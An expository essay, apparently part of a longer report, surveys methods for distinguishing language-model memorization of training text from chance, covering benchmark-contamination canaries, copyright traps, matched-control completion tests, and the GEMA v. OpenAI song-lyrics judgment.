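A model's matching the official answers to faulty MMLU questions is fairly weak evidence that it learned them from MMLU. The official answer to a faulty question isn't always wrong, since the question may instead have several right answers or leave out necessary context. Many of the law questions, for instance, don't specify that American law applies, so a model that assumed it did could give the official answer without having seen the question. The faulty logic questions come mostly from an educational website. If the website has the same wrong answers, a model could have learned them there instead.

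Philippov, Salman and colleagues (2026), in *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026*, reached the opposite conclusion about another benchmark, which tests whether a model can tell which meaning a word has in a sentence. Professional dictionary editors changed 211 of its labels. GPT-5.5 matched the new label for 190 of these and the old one for 5, whereas a model that had memorized the old labels would have matched them much more often.

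However, GPT-5.5 had also helped select the questions for review, which were chosen because a panel of models disagreed with the old labels. This selection tends to leave out the wrong labels that models would repeat. Philippov and colleagues acknowledge that some of the other 4,554 labels may be wrong. Their result shows that GPT-5.5 did not simply repeat the old labels on the disputed questions, but not how often it repeated errors that nobody reviewed.

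Programming mistakes allow a similar comparison. *LLMs are Bug Replicators* (2025) had seven models complete code in places where programmers had once introduced bugs. 44.44 percent of the bugs the models wrote were identical to the historical ones. The models may have memorized them, but the surrounding code could also have led a model and a programmer to make the same mistake independently, such as leaving out a check for an empty value.

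An arbitrary detail is better evidence of copying than a natural mistake, even when the detail is correct. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a programming problem whose hidden tests required a parameter named "edit_only", which the problem statement did not explicitly require. GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned the parameter and roughly when the software project had introduced it. The model is unlikely to have guessed that name, but it could have learned it from the project's public release notes rather than from the benchmark. The example is therefore evidence that the model drew on information from the project, and the benchmark's solution is only one possible source.

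### When models make the same mistakes independently

The exam argument assumes that people who work separately rarely make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption for language models, using answers from two public leaderboards. They counted how often the wrong answers matched when both models in a pair got a question wrong.

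| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Agreement expected from random wrong answers | Average observed agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 33.3% | 60% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 12.7% | 42.3% |

These averages make shared wrong answers much weaker evidence of copying. If wrong answers were random, two models that both missed ten HELM questions would give the same wrong answer to all ten about once in 59,000 times. With a 60 percent chance of agreement on each question, they would do so about once in 165 times. An index like omega would also be misleading if it assumed random agreement. Among 100 questions that both models missed, random agreement would produce an average of 33.3 matches, with a standard deviation of 4.7. A typical pair has 60 matches, so it would score 5.7, higher than the two students in the example, even if neither model had copied the other.

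Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more than others, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Some wrong answers are more plausible than others, and models learn from overlapping data, which may contain the same misconceptions. Both leaderboards also use questions from MMLU, where the official answer is sometimes wrong. Two perfect models would give the same correct answer to each of these questions and be marked wrong, so faulty labels may explain part of the high agreement among accurate models.

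Philippov and colleagues found strong agreement between models even where professional editors had checked the labels. On the hardest questions, with closely related meanings grouped together, pairs of models had a chance-corrected agreement score of 0.932, compared with 0.805 for pairs of human experts, where 1 is perfect agreement. For the word "negotiation" in the phrase "negotiation text", three leading models gave the same meaning as the old label, though all three editors had rejected that meaning. The models could have memorized this error, but it is also a plausible misreading that several models could make independently.

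The right baseline also depends on which models are being compared. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) tested four pairs of models on hard science questions. Among comparisons in which at least one model was wrong, the share in which both gave the same wrong answer ranged from 2.1 percent for one pair to 46.5 percent for another. This share also depends on how often the models are wrong, unlike the figures from Kim and colleagues, so the two sets of results are not directly comparable.

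Shared errors can still reveal a link if agreement is far above the right baseline. On HELM, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 missed roughly 3,090 of the same questions, about 22 percent of the total, and gave the same wrong answer to all but about four of them (99.87 percent agreement). Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated relationship between the two models. One model may derive from the other, or both from a third, but the matching errors cannot show which.

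Bradley (2024), in *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, arranged models into families by their patterns of wrong answers, much as editors do with manuscripts. This resemblance is evidence of a common source, but it does not show that a model copied any particular answer.

### Random canaries

Researchers can avoid estimating how often models make the same natural mistakes by planting a random string in the training data. *The Secret Sharer* (2018) introduced this approach. The planted string is called a canary, and might be a sentence containing a random nine-digit number. After training, the researchers rank all the numbers that they could have planted by how probable the model finds each one in that sentence. They then calculate

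exposure = log₂(number of possible canaries) − log₂(rank of the planted canary)

For a nine-digit number there are a billion possibilities, which gives these values:

| Rank of the planted number | Exposure | Chance of ranking at least this high without training on it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.9 | 1 in 1 billion |
| 1,000 | 19.9 | 1 in 1 million |
| 1 million | 10.0 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 500 million | 1.0 | 1 in 2 |

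Because researchers choose a canary's number at random, it is equally likely to have any rank in the preferences of a model that never trained on the canary. The chance of a given rank is therefore known. The model may strongly prefer some numbers, such as 123456789, but its preferences cannot depend on which number the researchers drew. This holds even for two models with the same data and methods, provided that neither trained on the canary. Wrong benchmark labels and programming bugs aren't assigned at random, so they offer no such guarantee.

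Ranking a billion numbers takes a lot of computing, so researchers often use a sample. *A Note On Interpreting Canary Exposure* (Jagielski, 2023) describes comparing each canary with random reference strings withheld from training. The sample size limits the score. With 1,000 references, exposure cannot exceed about 10, even if the canary would have ranked first among a billion. Exposure scores from different sets of candidates are therefore not directly comparable.

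*Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) planted secret codes in fine-tuning examples. It checked whether the model generated the codes, and also used exposure to check whether the model assigned them a higher probability than alternative codes. Exposure can reveal memorization even when the model never writes the code, because it can detect a small increase in probability.

A similar test is possible for a whole benchmark. *Detecting Benchmark Contamination Through Watermarking* (2025) hides a statistical pattern in the wording of the questions and then looks for traces of it in a model. Stronger patterns and more repetitions made contamination easier to detect. When a result has a one-in-a-million chance of arising without contamination, the paper describes the probability of error as only one in a million. But that figure is the test's false-positive rate, not the probability that a flagged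 model is clean.

### Copyright traps for models

Authors could use canaries to find out whether a developer trained on their books. In *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models*, Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024) inserted made-up passages, or traps, into books and trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model from scratch. They chose a model this small because it would memorize little of its training data naturally. Because they inserted the traps at random, they could attribute differences in memorization to the traps themselves. Detection of long traps repeated many times reached an AUC of 0.75, where 0.5 is chance. This accuracy is useful across many traps, but a single trap would be poor evidence against a developer.

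Text is much easier to detect when it appears repeatedly in the training data. *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data* (2026) added benchmark questions to a model's training data. Its strongest comparison relied on a reference model that was similar but lacked those questions, which outsiders would rarely have. Even with this reference, the AUC was only about 0.55 at the lowest level of contamination, compared with more than 0.96 at the highest. *Excess Separability* (2026) cites a method that examined a model's internal activity and had an AUC of 0.540 for text that had appeared once in training and 0.519 for text that had appeared twice.

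A trap works best when it appears many times in the training data, but developers often remove duplicates. *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024) addresses this with "fuzzy" traps, which are slightly different versions of the same passage. A filter for exact duplicates would leave them in, although a filter for near-duplicates might remove them.

Other filters could remove the traps because random or repetitive text looks like junk. If a filter deletes the traps but keeps the rest of the book, the test will find nothing even though the developer trained on it. Some benchmark makers instead use canaries as labels that help developers exclude the benchmark from training, and OpenAI recommends strict filtering of this kind. Failing to find such a canary in a model is poor evidence that the model never saw the questions, because another website may have copied the questions without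 the canary.

Finding a trap shows only that the model trained on some text containing it, which could be a pirated copy or a quotation on another website. As with the fictitious residents of Lebanon, it does not show how much of the rest the model memorized, or that a particular output came from the book.

The most serious limitation is that someone has to plant the trap before the developer collects the data. An author can add one to a new edition, but older copies will not contain it. Benchmark makers can instead withhold a random selection of questions at release, as *Excess Separability* recommends. Auditors can later compare the model's behaviour on the published and withheld questions, which differ only by chance. Nobody withheld a random selection of sentences from the 1962 lighthouse story, so researchers would have to choose matched controls themselves, and any systematic difference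 between the controls and the story could look like memorization.

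## Experiments on verbatim reproduction by language models

Most of the text that language models train on contains no planted strings, so researchers usually test for memorization with ordinary passages. They split a training passage in two, give the model the first part (the prefix), and check whether it produces the rest (the suffix). If the 1962 lighthouse story were in a model's training data, they might give the model 50 tokens of it and compare the next 50 tokens it generates with the original.

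The result depends on how software picks each token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so each prefix has a single continuation, which either matches the original or doesn't. Software can also draw tokens at random according to their probabilities. In that case, researchers can calculate the chance that one attempt would produce the whole suffix without generating any text. They feed the original passage to the model and multiply the probabilities of the suffix's tokens. This method also detects passages that greedy decoding narrowly misses.

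The test prompts a model with a prefix from the original, so it measures what the model can reproduce for someone who already has part of the text, not how often it reproduces text under ordinary prompts. Researchers also use this kind of test to check whether a model was trained on a benchmark question, but that use has its own difficulties.

### Completing passages that were removed from training

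Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, tested whether a model's ability to complete a passage verbatim shows that it trained on that passage. They trained models on 33.6 billion tokens of web text and prompted them with the first 25 tokens of every training document. A model with 1.6 billion parameters reproduced the next 25 tokens exactly in 151,598 cases. They then deleted every occurrence of those 50-token passages from the training data and trained a model from scratch on the remaining text.

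The new model still completed about 40 percent of the deleted passages. Liu and colleagues searched the training data for text resembling a random sample of the passages it completed, and found near-duplicates of every one. A search for exact copies can miss a near-duplicate that differs only by a date or a missing comma. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) describes a repeat of the experiment with another model, in which many of the memorized passages were software licences and other boilerplate, which tend to exist in many slightly different versions.

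Liu and colleagues also tried a much stricter filter, which removed any 50-token stretch of training data that shared five consecutive tokens with a memorized passage. Completions fell to about 1 percent, and more of those that remained were simple patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals. They found no completions of deleted passages that they would call creative.

Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, reply that a near-duplicate of training text should count as training text. They count a passage as a member of the training data if the data contain a passage of the same length that differs from it by no more than a chosen number of edits. By this definition, a model that completes a deleted passage after training on near-copies has memorized it, and the 40 percent figure is no longer evidence against the completion test. The reply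 is weaker for the remaining 1 percent, because the strict filter removes most near-copies. Predictability is a better explanation for those completions.

The two groups disagree less than this suggests, because Liu and colleagues also attribute the completions to near-duplicates and simple patterns. Near-copies should count if the question is whether an output derives from the training data. But a publisher may want to prove that a developer trained on the publisher's edition of the lighthouse story. It can't prove this from a completion if a magazine reprint with two words changed was also online.

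Liu and colleagues also showed that someone could deliberately hide a source. They took short texts too recent to be in the models' training data, including an excerpt from a newspaper article about the sprinter Noah Lyles. They made up to 2,000 altered versions of each text by replacing tokens at random, switching letters between upper and lower case, or keeping only short chunks. After fine-tuning on the altered versions, many of the models could reproduce the original, although the short chunks worked poorly. Even a model with 0.5 billion parameters completed a text verbatim after training on versions in which half the tokens were random. When a model succeeded, its output came entirely from the fine-tuning data, yet a search of those data for long shared strings would have found nothing.

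### Matched controls

To separate memorization from predictability, Cooper and colleagues run the same test on matched controls. They show why this is needed with a deliberately silly experiment, asking a chatbot version of OLMo 2 32B, a model with public training data, to repeat passages from Wikipedia. It exactly repeated 70.1 percent of the passages from its training data and 70.6 percent of passages from articles that appeared after its training data ended, so the first figure is not evidence of memorization.

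An earlier method searches for a prompt that makes a model produce a target text, and counts the text as memorized if the prompt is shorter than the target. After loosening the criterion for a successful prompt, Cooper and colleagues found a 14-token prompt for a 17-token saying by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky, "You miss 100% of the shots you don't take." But they also found a 22-token prompt for a 23-token remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026, long after the model's training ended. So although the model may well have memorized Gretzky's saying, finding a shorter prompt for it doesn't show that it did.

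The comparison works if the candidate passage and the controls are exchangeable. This means that if the candidate were itself a non-member, its score would be just like another control's, and every ranking of the scores would be equally likely. To approximate this, researchers choose controls with the same source, format and length as the candidate, and test them with the same model, kind of prompt and decoding method. They then calculate

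p = (1 + number of controls that score at least as high as the candidate) / (N + 1)

where N is the number of controls and the score is usually the probability of the suffix.

Suppose researchers test a passage from the lighthouse story against 999 controls, and three score higher. Then p = (1 + 3) / (999 + 1) = 0.004. If the passage were a non-member, it would be equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the ranking, so it would rank in the top four 4 times in 1,000. The 1 in the numerator counts the passage itself. Without it, a passage that scored higher than every control would have a p-value of zero, but 999 controls are enough to justify a p-value only as low as 0.001.

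Statisticians call this a conformal test. Unlike the omega index for copied exam answers, it doesn't require the scores to follow a bell curve or any other particular shape. The researchers choose the highest false-positive rate they will accept before looking at the scores. If they choose 1 percent, the lighthouse passage meets the threshold, because 0.004 is below 0.01. With 999 controls, a 1 percent limit means that a passage has to score strictly higher than the tenth-highest control.

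### What the conformal test certifies

The test limits how often researchers mistakenly call a matched non-member memorized. The probability that the lighthouse passage was memorized also depends on the base rate of memorization, so a p-value of 0.004 does not mean that this probability is 99.6 percent.

The limit is also an average over all the sets of controls the researchers could have drawn. With 5,000 controls and a nominal rate of 0.1 percent, the actual false-positive rate would be between 0.03 and 0.2 percent for 95 percent of possible sets. The limit applies to one passage at a time, so anyone who tested 5,000 non-members at this rate should expect about five false claims. Cooper and colleagues calculate that, with a standard correction, researchers would need about five million controls to keep the chance of any false claim among 5,000 candidates below 0.1 percent.

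The test does not limit the rate of false negatives, so a passage's failure is not evidence that it was absent from the training data. The model may never have trained on the passage, training may have left little trace of it, or a different prompt may have been needed to bring it out.

The test's reliability depends on how well the controls match the candidate. Text written after a model's training data ended is a natural choice, but it may describe new people and events that are harder to predict. If so, the controls score too low and the test flags too many passages. Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that some mismatch can remain no matter how carefully researchers choose the controls. Sometimes no close match exists. For example, Arthur Conan Doyle died in 1930, so there are no new Sherlock Holmes stories by him to use as controls. Researchers would have to use other mysteries and make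 a weaker claim.

The opposite mistake is to include controls that were in the training data, for instance because a new article quotes an old one. These controls tend to score too high, which makes the test miss memorized passages but doesn't produce false claims of memorization.

### Results on Wikipedia

Cooper and colleagues tested the base version of OLMo 2 32B on 5,000 passages from Wikipedia entries dated between January 2021 and December 2023, which were in its training data. The controls were 5,000 passages from entries dated 2024. The table shows how often greedy decoding from a 50-token prefix reproduced the suffix exactly.

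| Suffix length | Members | Matched controls |
|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 65% | 58% |
| 10 tokens | 7.54% | 1.84% |
| 50 tokens | 0.74% | 0.04% |

For the two longer suffixes, the last column gives the false-positive floor, the lowest false-positive rate that the controls can establish for this test. At 10 tokens, the floor is 24 percent of the rate for members, so predictability could account for about a quarter of the matches that would otherwise look like memorization. An exact match is about 4 times as likely for a member as for a non-member at 10 tokens, and about 18 times as likely at 50.

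The second ratio is probably too low. The model reproduced only one of the 5,000 controls at 50 tokens, and the formula's extra 1 raises the floor from 0.02 to 0.04 percent. That one control also contained text that predates the training cutoff, so it wasn't a false positive.

Greedy decoding misses much of what the model has memorized, so Cooper and colleagues also calculated each suffix's probability under a common sampling setting that draws each token from the 40 most probable. Longer suffixes are harder to reproduce but provide better evidence of memorization. At a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent, a 10-token suffix needed a probability above 0.95 to count as memorized, because so many of the controls were easy to predict, while a 50-token suffix needed only about 0.000009. After subtracting the false-positive rate, they estimated that 1.06 percent of the 10-token suffixes and 2.64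 percent of the 50-token suffixes were memorized.

A few bad controls can greatly lower the estimate. Cooper and colleagues found that 12 of their 5,000 controls contained older text. Removing those 12 raised the estimate for 50-token suffixes from 0.44 to 3.06 percent at the strictest setting, where the single highest-scoring control sets the threshold.

### Whole books

A copyright dispute usually concerns how much of one particular book a model has memorized. Cooper and colleagues examined four books from the training data of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and paired each with a book that the same author published after the training data cutoff. They divided each book into heavily overlapping 100-token passages and calculated the model's probability of generating the last 50 tokens of each passage given the first 50.

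The threshold for the older book was the highest score of any passage in the newer book, rounded up to the next power of ten. The table shows the share of each older book's characters that fell within at least one suffix above the threshold. The last column counts only suffixes at least 100,000 times as probable as the threshold.

| Book in the training data | Control book | Threshold | Share above threshold | Share far above it |
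|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Da Vinci Code* | *The Secret of Secrets* | 10⁻²¹ | 68.5% | 55.6% |
| *The Hunger Games* | *Sunrise on the Reaping* | 10⁻²⁷ | 53.3% | 46.4% |
| *We Were Eight Years in Power* | *The Message* | 10⁻²⁴ | 31.3% | 28.4% |
| *Killer Instinct* | *The Oligarch's Daughter* | 10⁻²⁴ | almost none | almost none |

These thresholds are less extreme than they look. A 50-token suffix has a probability of 10⁻²¹ if the model gives each correct token a probability of about 38 percent on average. Picking 50 tokens at random from a vocabulary of 100,000 would produce a given suffix with a probability of 10⁻²⁵⁰. Like counting possible melodies, this second calculation makes coincidence look far too unlikely because it ignores how predictable ordinary prose is.

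A model doesn't necessarily memorize a book it was trained on. The thriller *Killer Instinct* was in the training data, but its passages scored no higher overall than those of a book that wasn't.

Before setting the thresholds, Cooper and colleagues had to remove quotations from the control books. *Sunrise on the Reaping*, for example, quotes *The Hunger Games* and repeatedly quotes Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven". A model is likely to have memorized such lines. Because a single passage sets the threshold, one famous quotation could raise it almost to 1 and hide nearly all the memorization in the older book. The researchers went through the highest-scoring passages, had the chatbot Claude search the web for earlier sources, and checked every match by hand before removing it.

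This cleaning needs care because each removal can only lower the threshold and so increase apparent memorization. Requiring a verified earlier source for each removal is a reasonable safeguard. However, the researchers left quotations in the older books, so any lines *The Da Vinci Code* quotes from earlier texts can count towards its 68.5 percent even if the model learned them elsewhere.

The comparison of books also has no certified false-positive rate, because overlapping passages from one novel are not independent samples from a population, and another control book might have set a higher threshold. But the shares fall fairly slowly as the threshold rises, so the finding that the model memorized much of the first three books doesn't depend on the exact threshold.

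### Memorized text that nobody could extract

Most of the memorized passages would almost never appear in an output. If a suffix has probability p on each attempt, the chance of producing it at least once in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

This reaches 95 percent when n is about 3/p. At the threshold for *The Da Vinci Code*, n is 3 × 10²¹ attempts, which would take nearly seven times the age of the universe at a thousand attempts per second.

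With a budget of 100,000 attempts per passage, the probability has to be at least 0.00003, or about 81 percent per token on average. Only 12.3 percent of *The Da Vinci Code* meets this standard. Cooper and colleagues propose reserving the term "extractable memorization" for text that scores above the threshold and that someone could realistically get the model to produce.

The 68.5 percent figure is relevant to whether the model's parameters contain information about the book's wording, while the 12.3 percent figure is closer to how much of the book a determined user could obtain. A search procedure that tracks many promising continuations at once, used in place of random sampling, recovered 10.4 percent of the book verbatim with about as much computation as 20 random attempts per passage. The recovered text included passages that 100,000 random attempts would probably have missed.

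### Training with and without a passage

Matched controls compare different passages in one model. Counterfactual memorization instead compares the same passage in different models:

memorization of x = average score on x of models trained with x − average score on x of models trained without x

*Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (2021) introduced a score that compares how well models predict a passage when they have trained on it and when they have not. This is the most direct test of whether training on a passage made a model more likely to produce it. The comparison is meant to filter out common knowledge, which a model can acquire without any one document. According to the survey *Undesirable Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024), the researchers trained 400 models on different subsets of a dataset, so that some models had trained on each document and others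 had not. The documents with the highest scores tended to be unusual, such as text in capital letters, tables, bulleted lists and text in several languages.

Training hundreds of models is practical only when they are small, and the researchers acknowledged that theirs were orders of magnitude smaller than GPT-3. The method also underestimates memorization of duplicated text. If "The Raven" appears in a thousand documents, each document's score is close to zero even though the model can recite the poem. Researchers would have to remove all the copies together to measure how well the model has memorized it.

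### Comparing a suffix with its usual probability

Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh (2026), in *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization*, tried to obtain similar information from a single model. A model might complete "The murder was committed by" with "John Doe" simply because that is a common placeholder name. They therefore divide the probability of the suffix s after its own prefix q by its average probability after random prefixes from the training data:

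ratio = P(s | q) / P(s)

Suppose a name has a probability of 20 percent after its own prefix. If it averages 5 percent after random prefixes, the ratio of the two probabilities is only 4, but if it averages 0.01 percent, the ratio is 2,000, which suggests that the model associates the name with that prefix. The highest-scoring example that Tiwari and colleagues list ends in "South Atlantic Sea Zone", and their web search for the sequence found only one result, the text in the training data.

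They applied this measure to older public models, using 5,000 random prefixes for each estimate. Of the sequences that counted as memorized based on probability alone, 55 to 90 percent failed the new test. The 90 percent figure is for four-token names, which are especially likely to be common. In a separate collection of 100-token sequences that each occur exactly once in the training data, about 40 percent still failed. As in the deletion experiment, a sequence that occurs only once can still have many near-copies.

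Tiwari and colleagues checked the measure against counterfactual memorization on 50 sequences, which required training a separate small model without each one. The correlation was 0.71, which is high enough for ranking sequences but not for settling a dispute about one of them. They derived their threshold for the ratio from the average over text known to be easy to predict, and it doesn't guarantee any particular false-positive rate.

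The ratio also measures how common a suffix is in general, not how easily a reader could guess it from its prefix. The numbers from 26 to 50 are an unlikely continuation of a random web page, but an obvious one after the numbers from 1 to 25. The ratio for this suffix could therefore be very high even if the model had never seen the sequence.

### Recitation, reconstruction and recollection

*Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect* (Prashanth, Deng and colleagues, 2024) sorts passages that models complete verbatim into three groups. The experiments gave Pythia models, whose training data are public, 32 tokens of a passage and tested whether they reproduced the next 32. Recitation covers passages with at least six duplicates in the data, such as Bible verses and licences. Reconstruction covers passages that repeat a phrase or increase a number step by step, which a model could complete without having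 seen them. Recollection covers all other passages that the models completed.

Recitation made up most of the completed passages in every model. Recollection grew from 4.49 percent of the passages in the smallest model to 11.34 percent in the largest, with 12 billion parameters. The share of reconstruction barely changed, so even the small models could continue simple patterns.

Prashanth and colleagues looked for only two kinds of pattern, so some passages in the recollection group are probably predictable for other reasons. They report that much of the code in that group follows templates their rules did not detect. The 11.34 percent figure is therefore better read as an upper estimate of how much the model memorized from a few exposures.

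The measures can disagree about the same passage, as this table shows for three typical cases.

| Measure | Licence found in thousands of documents | Simple count | Rare passage learned from one document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched controls (other prose) | Memorized | Memorized, unless the controls also count | Memorized |
| Counterfactual, removing one document | Not memorized | Not memorized | Memorized |
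| Prior-aware ratio | Tends to count as common | May count as memorized | Memorized |
| Prashanth and colleagues' groups | Recitation | Reconstruction | Recollection |

Licence text causes the most disagreement. The model learned the wording from its training data, so matching output is derived from that data, but not from any single document. A percentage of "memorized" text is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how the researchers treated boilerplate such as licences.

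### Chance floors from unrelated books

A simpler control is to count how often a model's output matches a book unrelated to the prompt. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) used this control for models fine-tuned to expand plot summaries into prose. It counted every run of at least five matching words as reproduced text, after removing phrases already in the prompt. It compared the test books with unrelated books and with the text generated for those books. Both comparisons, which estimate how much text matches by chance, gave scores well below the main results.

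In the experiments where a model was fine-tuned on one author and tested on others, runs of five to nine words made up 76.6 percent of the text counted as reproduced. A floor is essential with matches this short, since a phrase like "I asked her if I" is common in fiction.

A comparison with unrelated books measures only the overlap that comes from ordinary English. The models were also working from detailed summaries of the passages, which supplied characters, events and some distinctive words. Cooper and colleagues object that a model could reassemble short matches from those words, even after the researchers removed any five-word phrases that the output shared with the prompt. Measuring this effect would require testing the model on similarly prepared summaries of books it had never seen. The objection matters much less for long matches, because a plot summary is very unlikely to lead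 a model to the same 50 words in the same order.

### Near-verbatim matches

An exact test finds no match if the model changes a single token. In the sentence about the lighthouse, replacing "whole bay" with "entire harbour" would prevent a match, although any reader would recognize the sentence. Researchers can allow for such changes by counting edits, meaning the fewest insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one passage into the other. The lighthouse example has two edits, both word substitutions.

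When Cooper and colleagues counted suffixes within five token edits of the original as matches, the share of *The Da Vinci Code* that someone could extract in 100,000 attempts rose from 12.3 to 18.7 percent. They used the control book to set a separate threshold for this test, because a looser definition of a match also makes accidental matches more likely.

There are too many possible near-copies to add up all their probabilities, so the researchers calculated a lower bound instead. By this method, the total amount memorized is 51.5 percent with near-copies allowed and 68.5 percent without. Every exact match is also a near-match, so allowing near-copies cannot reduce the true total. The drop occurs because the lower bound misses too much at very low probabilities.

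### What matching words cannot detect

Neither kind of matching can detect a paraphrase that changes most of the words. Suppose a chatbot writes, "At four he lit his lamp. An hour later, fog had swallowed the harbour." The order of events and the times come from the 1962 sentence, but hardly any of the phrasing does. A French translation might follow the story line by line and share no words with it. A model could also keep the plot but move it to a mountain hut, with snow instead of fog. All three outputs could derive from the story, but a completion test would count them as failures to reproduce it.

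A threshold that allowed enough edits to match the paraphrase would also match many unrelated sentences. Researchers could compare meanings instead of words, but Cooper and colleagues note that such a measure is hard to design without confusing memorization with generalization. For example, two stories about a lighthouse keeper will have similar meanings even if neither derives from the other.

Matched controls could in principle help here too. Researchers could give a model the opening situations of novels published before and after its training data ended, and ask it to continue each one. Readers who didn't know when each novel was published would rate how closely each continuation followed the real plot. These ratings would replace the probabilities as scores in the same p-value formula.

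## Copying in ordinary use and in disputes over deployed models

Completion tests give a model part of the original text, which most chatbot users don't have. Someone who asks for a story about a lighthouse keeper has probably never heard of the 1962 story and would not know if the chatbot recited a paragraph of it. To find out how often this happens, researchers have to collect outputs from ordinary prompts and search existing text for matching passages.

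### Chatbots compared with human writers

For *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models* (2024), Aerni, Rando and colleagues gave chatbots from four companies 3,696 ordinary prompts, such as a request for a travel blog post about Rwanda. The companies had not disclosed their training data, so the researchers compared the chatbots' answers with 10 terabytes of web text instead. They counted every run of at least 50 characters that matched the web text verbatim, excluding text already in the prompt.

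On average, such runs made up a share of the text that ranged from about 7 percent for Google's Gemini models to 15 percent for Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus. Long runs were much rarer. About 2.5 percent of outputs contained a matching run of 100 characters, and about 0.01 percent contained one of 1,000.

Fifty characters are only eight or nine words, too few to exclude stock phrases. One of the matches was "Just when we thought things couldn't get any worse", which many people must have written independently. To estimate how much of the overlap came from such phrases, the researchers ran the same search on short stories, explanations and film reviews that people had posted online after the models' training data ended. The median human text had no overlap in any of the three categories, while the models' medians were as high as 7.5 percent.

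Film reviews written by people, however, had more than 7 percent overlap on average. Most people had written their own reviews, but a few had copied nearly everything. Of 135 reviews that the researchers checked because they were at least 80 percent unoriginal, 101 copied older reviews on the same site and 21 copied reviews from other sites.

Comparing people and models on the same task accounts for phrases that the task makes likely, but not for differences in style. Chatbots tend to write more conventional prose than people on Reddit, so they may match more web pages even without memorizing any. Aerni and colleagues therefore also compared the models' news articles about events before their training data ended with their articles about later events. The overlap with web text was almost twice as high for the earlier events, which suggests that memorization contributed to it. But there were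 only 20 prompts of each kind, and the web text stopped in March 2022. It contained no reports of the newest events, so some of the difference would have arisen without memorization.

### Searching the whole training set

Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, used three models whose developers had published all of the training data, so they didn't need a substitute for it. The largest, OLMo 3, has 32 billion parameters and trained on about 6 trillion tokens. The researchers generated 10,000 outputs for each kind of prompt and searched the training data for every one.

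The prompts ranged from an empty prompt to the first 50 tokens of a training document. The others were a single common word, everyday sentences, and sentences from unseen sources that resembled the training data. The researchers first removed any sentence that was already in the training data, which for OLMo 3 meant dropping 826 of 2,000 everyday English sentences. Some of these may have been there because the training data included the website that collects them. But a model can also easily write a short sentence that matches text in such a large collection without having copied it.

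They therefore also made a count that included only matches of at least 50 tokens and excluded runs that repeat one phrase. The table shows the range across the models and collections they tested.

| Prompt | Outputs with a match of at least 50 tokens |
|---|---|
| None | 1.9% to 41.4% |
| Everyday sentence | 0.4% to 0.9% |
| Sentence resembling the training data | 1.4% to 2.8% |
| First 50 tokens of a training document | 9.0% to 13.6% |

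To compare ordinary prompting with a deliberate attempt at extraction, Barmina and colleagues calculate

propensity score = ordinary rate / (ordinary rate + extraction rate)

OLMo 3 produced long matches in 41.4 percent of outputs without a prompt and in 9.0 percent when prompted with training documents, so its score is 41.4 / (41.4 + 9.0), or 0.82. A score of 0.5 means the two rates are equal.

The length filter can reverse the result. When prompted with everyday English sentences, DFM Decoder, a model with further training in Danish, scored 0.61 for outputs that matched a training document in full. Most of these outputs were short, such as "Thank you!", and the score fell to zero when the researchers required at least 50 tokens.

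Most of the long matches in outputs generated without a prompt were boilerplate, such as software licences and code. These matches are very unlikely to be coincidences, but they usually can't be traced to one document. Boilerplate doesn't explain all the matches, because Comma, an English model, also reproduced long passages that occur only once in its training data. It did so in 6.6 percent of outputs without a prompt, compared with 5.1 percent when prompted with training documents.

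Neither study gives a rate for today's chatbots. Aerni and colleagues tested models from 2024, and Barmina and colleagues tested base models rather than finished chatbots. The later study also left out prompts that name a work without quoting it, the kind a claimant's lawyers used in Munich.

### GEMA v. OpenAI

GEMA, a German society that collects royalties for songwriters and music publishers, sued two OpenAI companies over nine song lyrics, including "Atemlos" by Kristina Bach and "Männer" by Herbert Grönemeyer. The Munich Regional Court ruled mostly in GEMA's favour on 11 November 2025. According to the judgment, LG München I's *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025), GEMA's lawyers had asked ChatGPT for the lyrics of each song by title and then for the chorus or a verse. ChatGPT answered without searching the web, and its answers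 were recognizably the lyrics, with changes.

Both sides agreed that OpenAI had trained its models on the lyrics, so access was not in dispute. OpenAI argued that the lawyers had provoked the outputs by trying prompts repeatedly and using custom versions of the chatbot that were told they were experts who knew all song lyrics. It also said that nearly all the outputs contained errors, which made them inventions rather than reproductions.

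OpenAI produced a riddle of thirteen questions to show that a user can steer a model to almost any text. The answers included another word for "without breath" and the result of six times six. Together they formed two lines from the chorus of "Atemlos" and two from "36 Grad". The judges thought the riddle helped GEMA, because it showed how much steering a user needs when the words come from the prompt. GEMA's prompts contained little more than a title. Telling a chatbot that it knows all lyrics may make it more likely to recite them, but doesn't supply the words.

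The court then ruled out chance in a single sentence, citing the complexity and length of the lyrics.

### Testing the court's inference

Suppose a model that had never seen a lyric could still guess each token correctly half the time from the title and the preceding words, which is a generous assumption. The table shows how often it would produce a passage by luck, including when a lawyer tries 1,000 times and keeps the best result.

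| Length of passage | One attempt | At least once in 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 5 tokens | 3% | Almost certain |
| 20 tokens | 1 in a million | 1 in 1,000 |
| 100 tokens | 1 in 10³⁰ | 1 in 10²⁷ |

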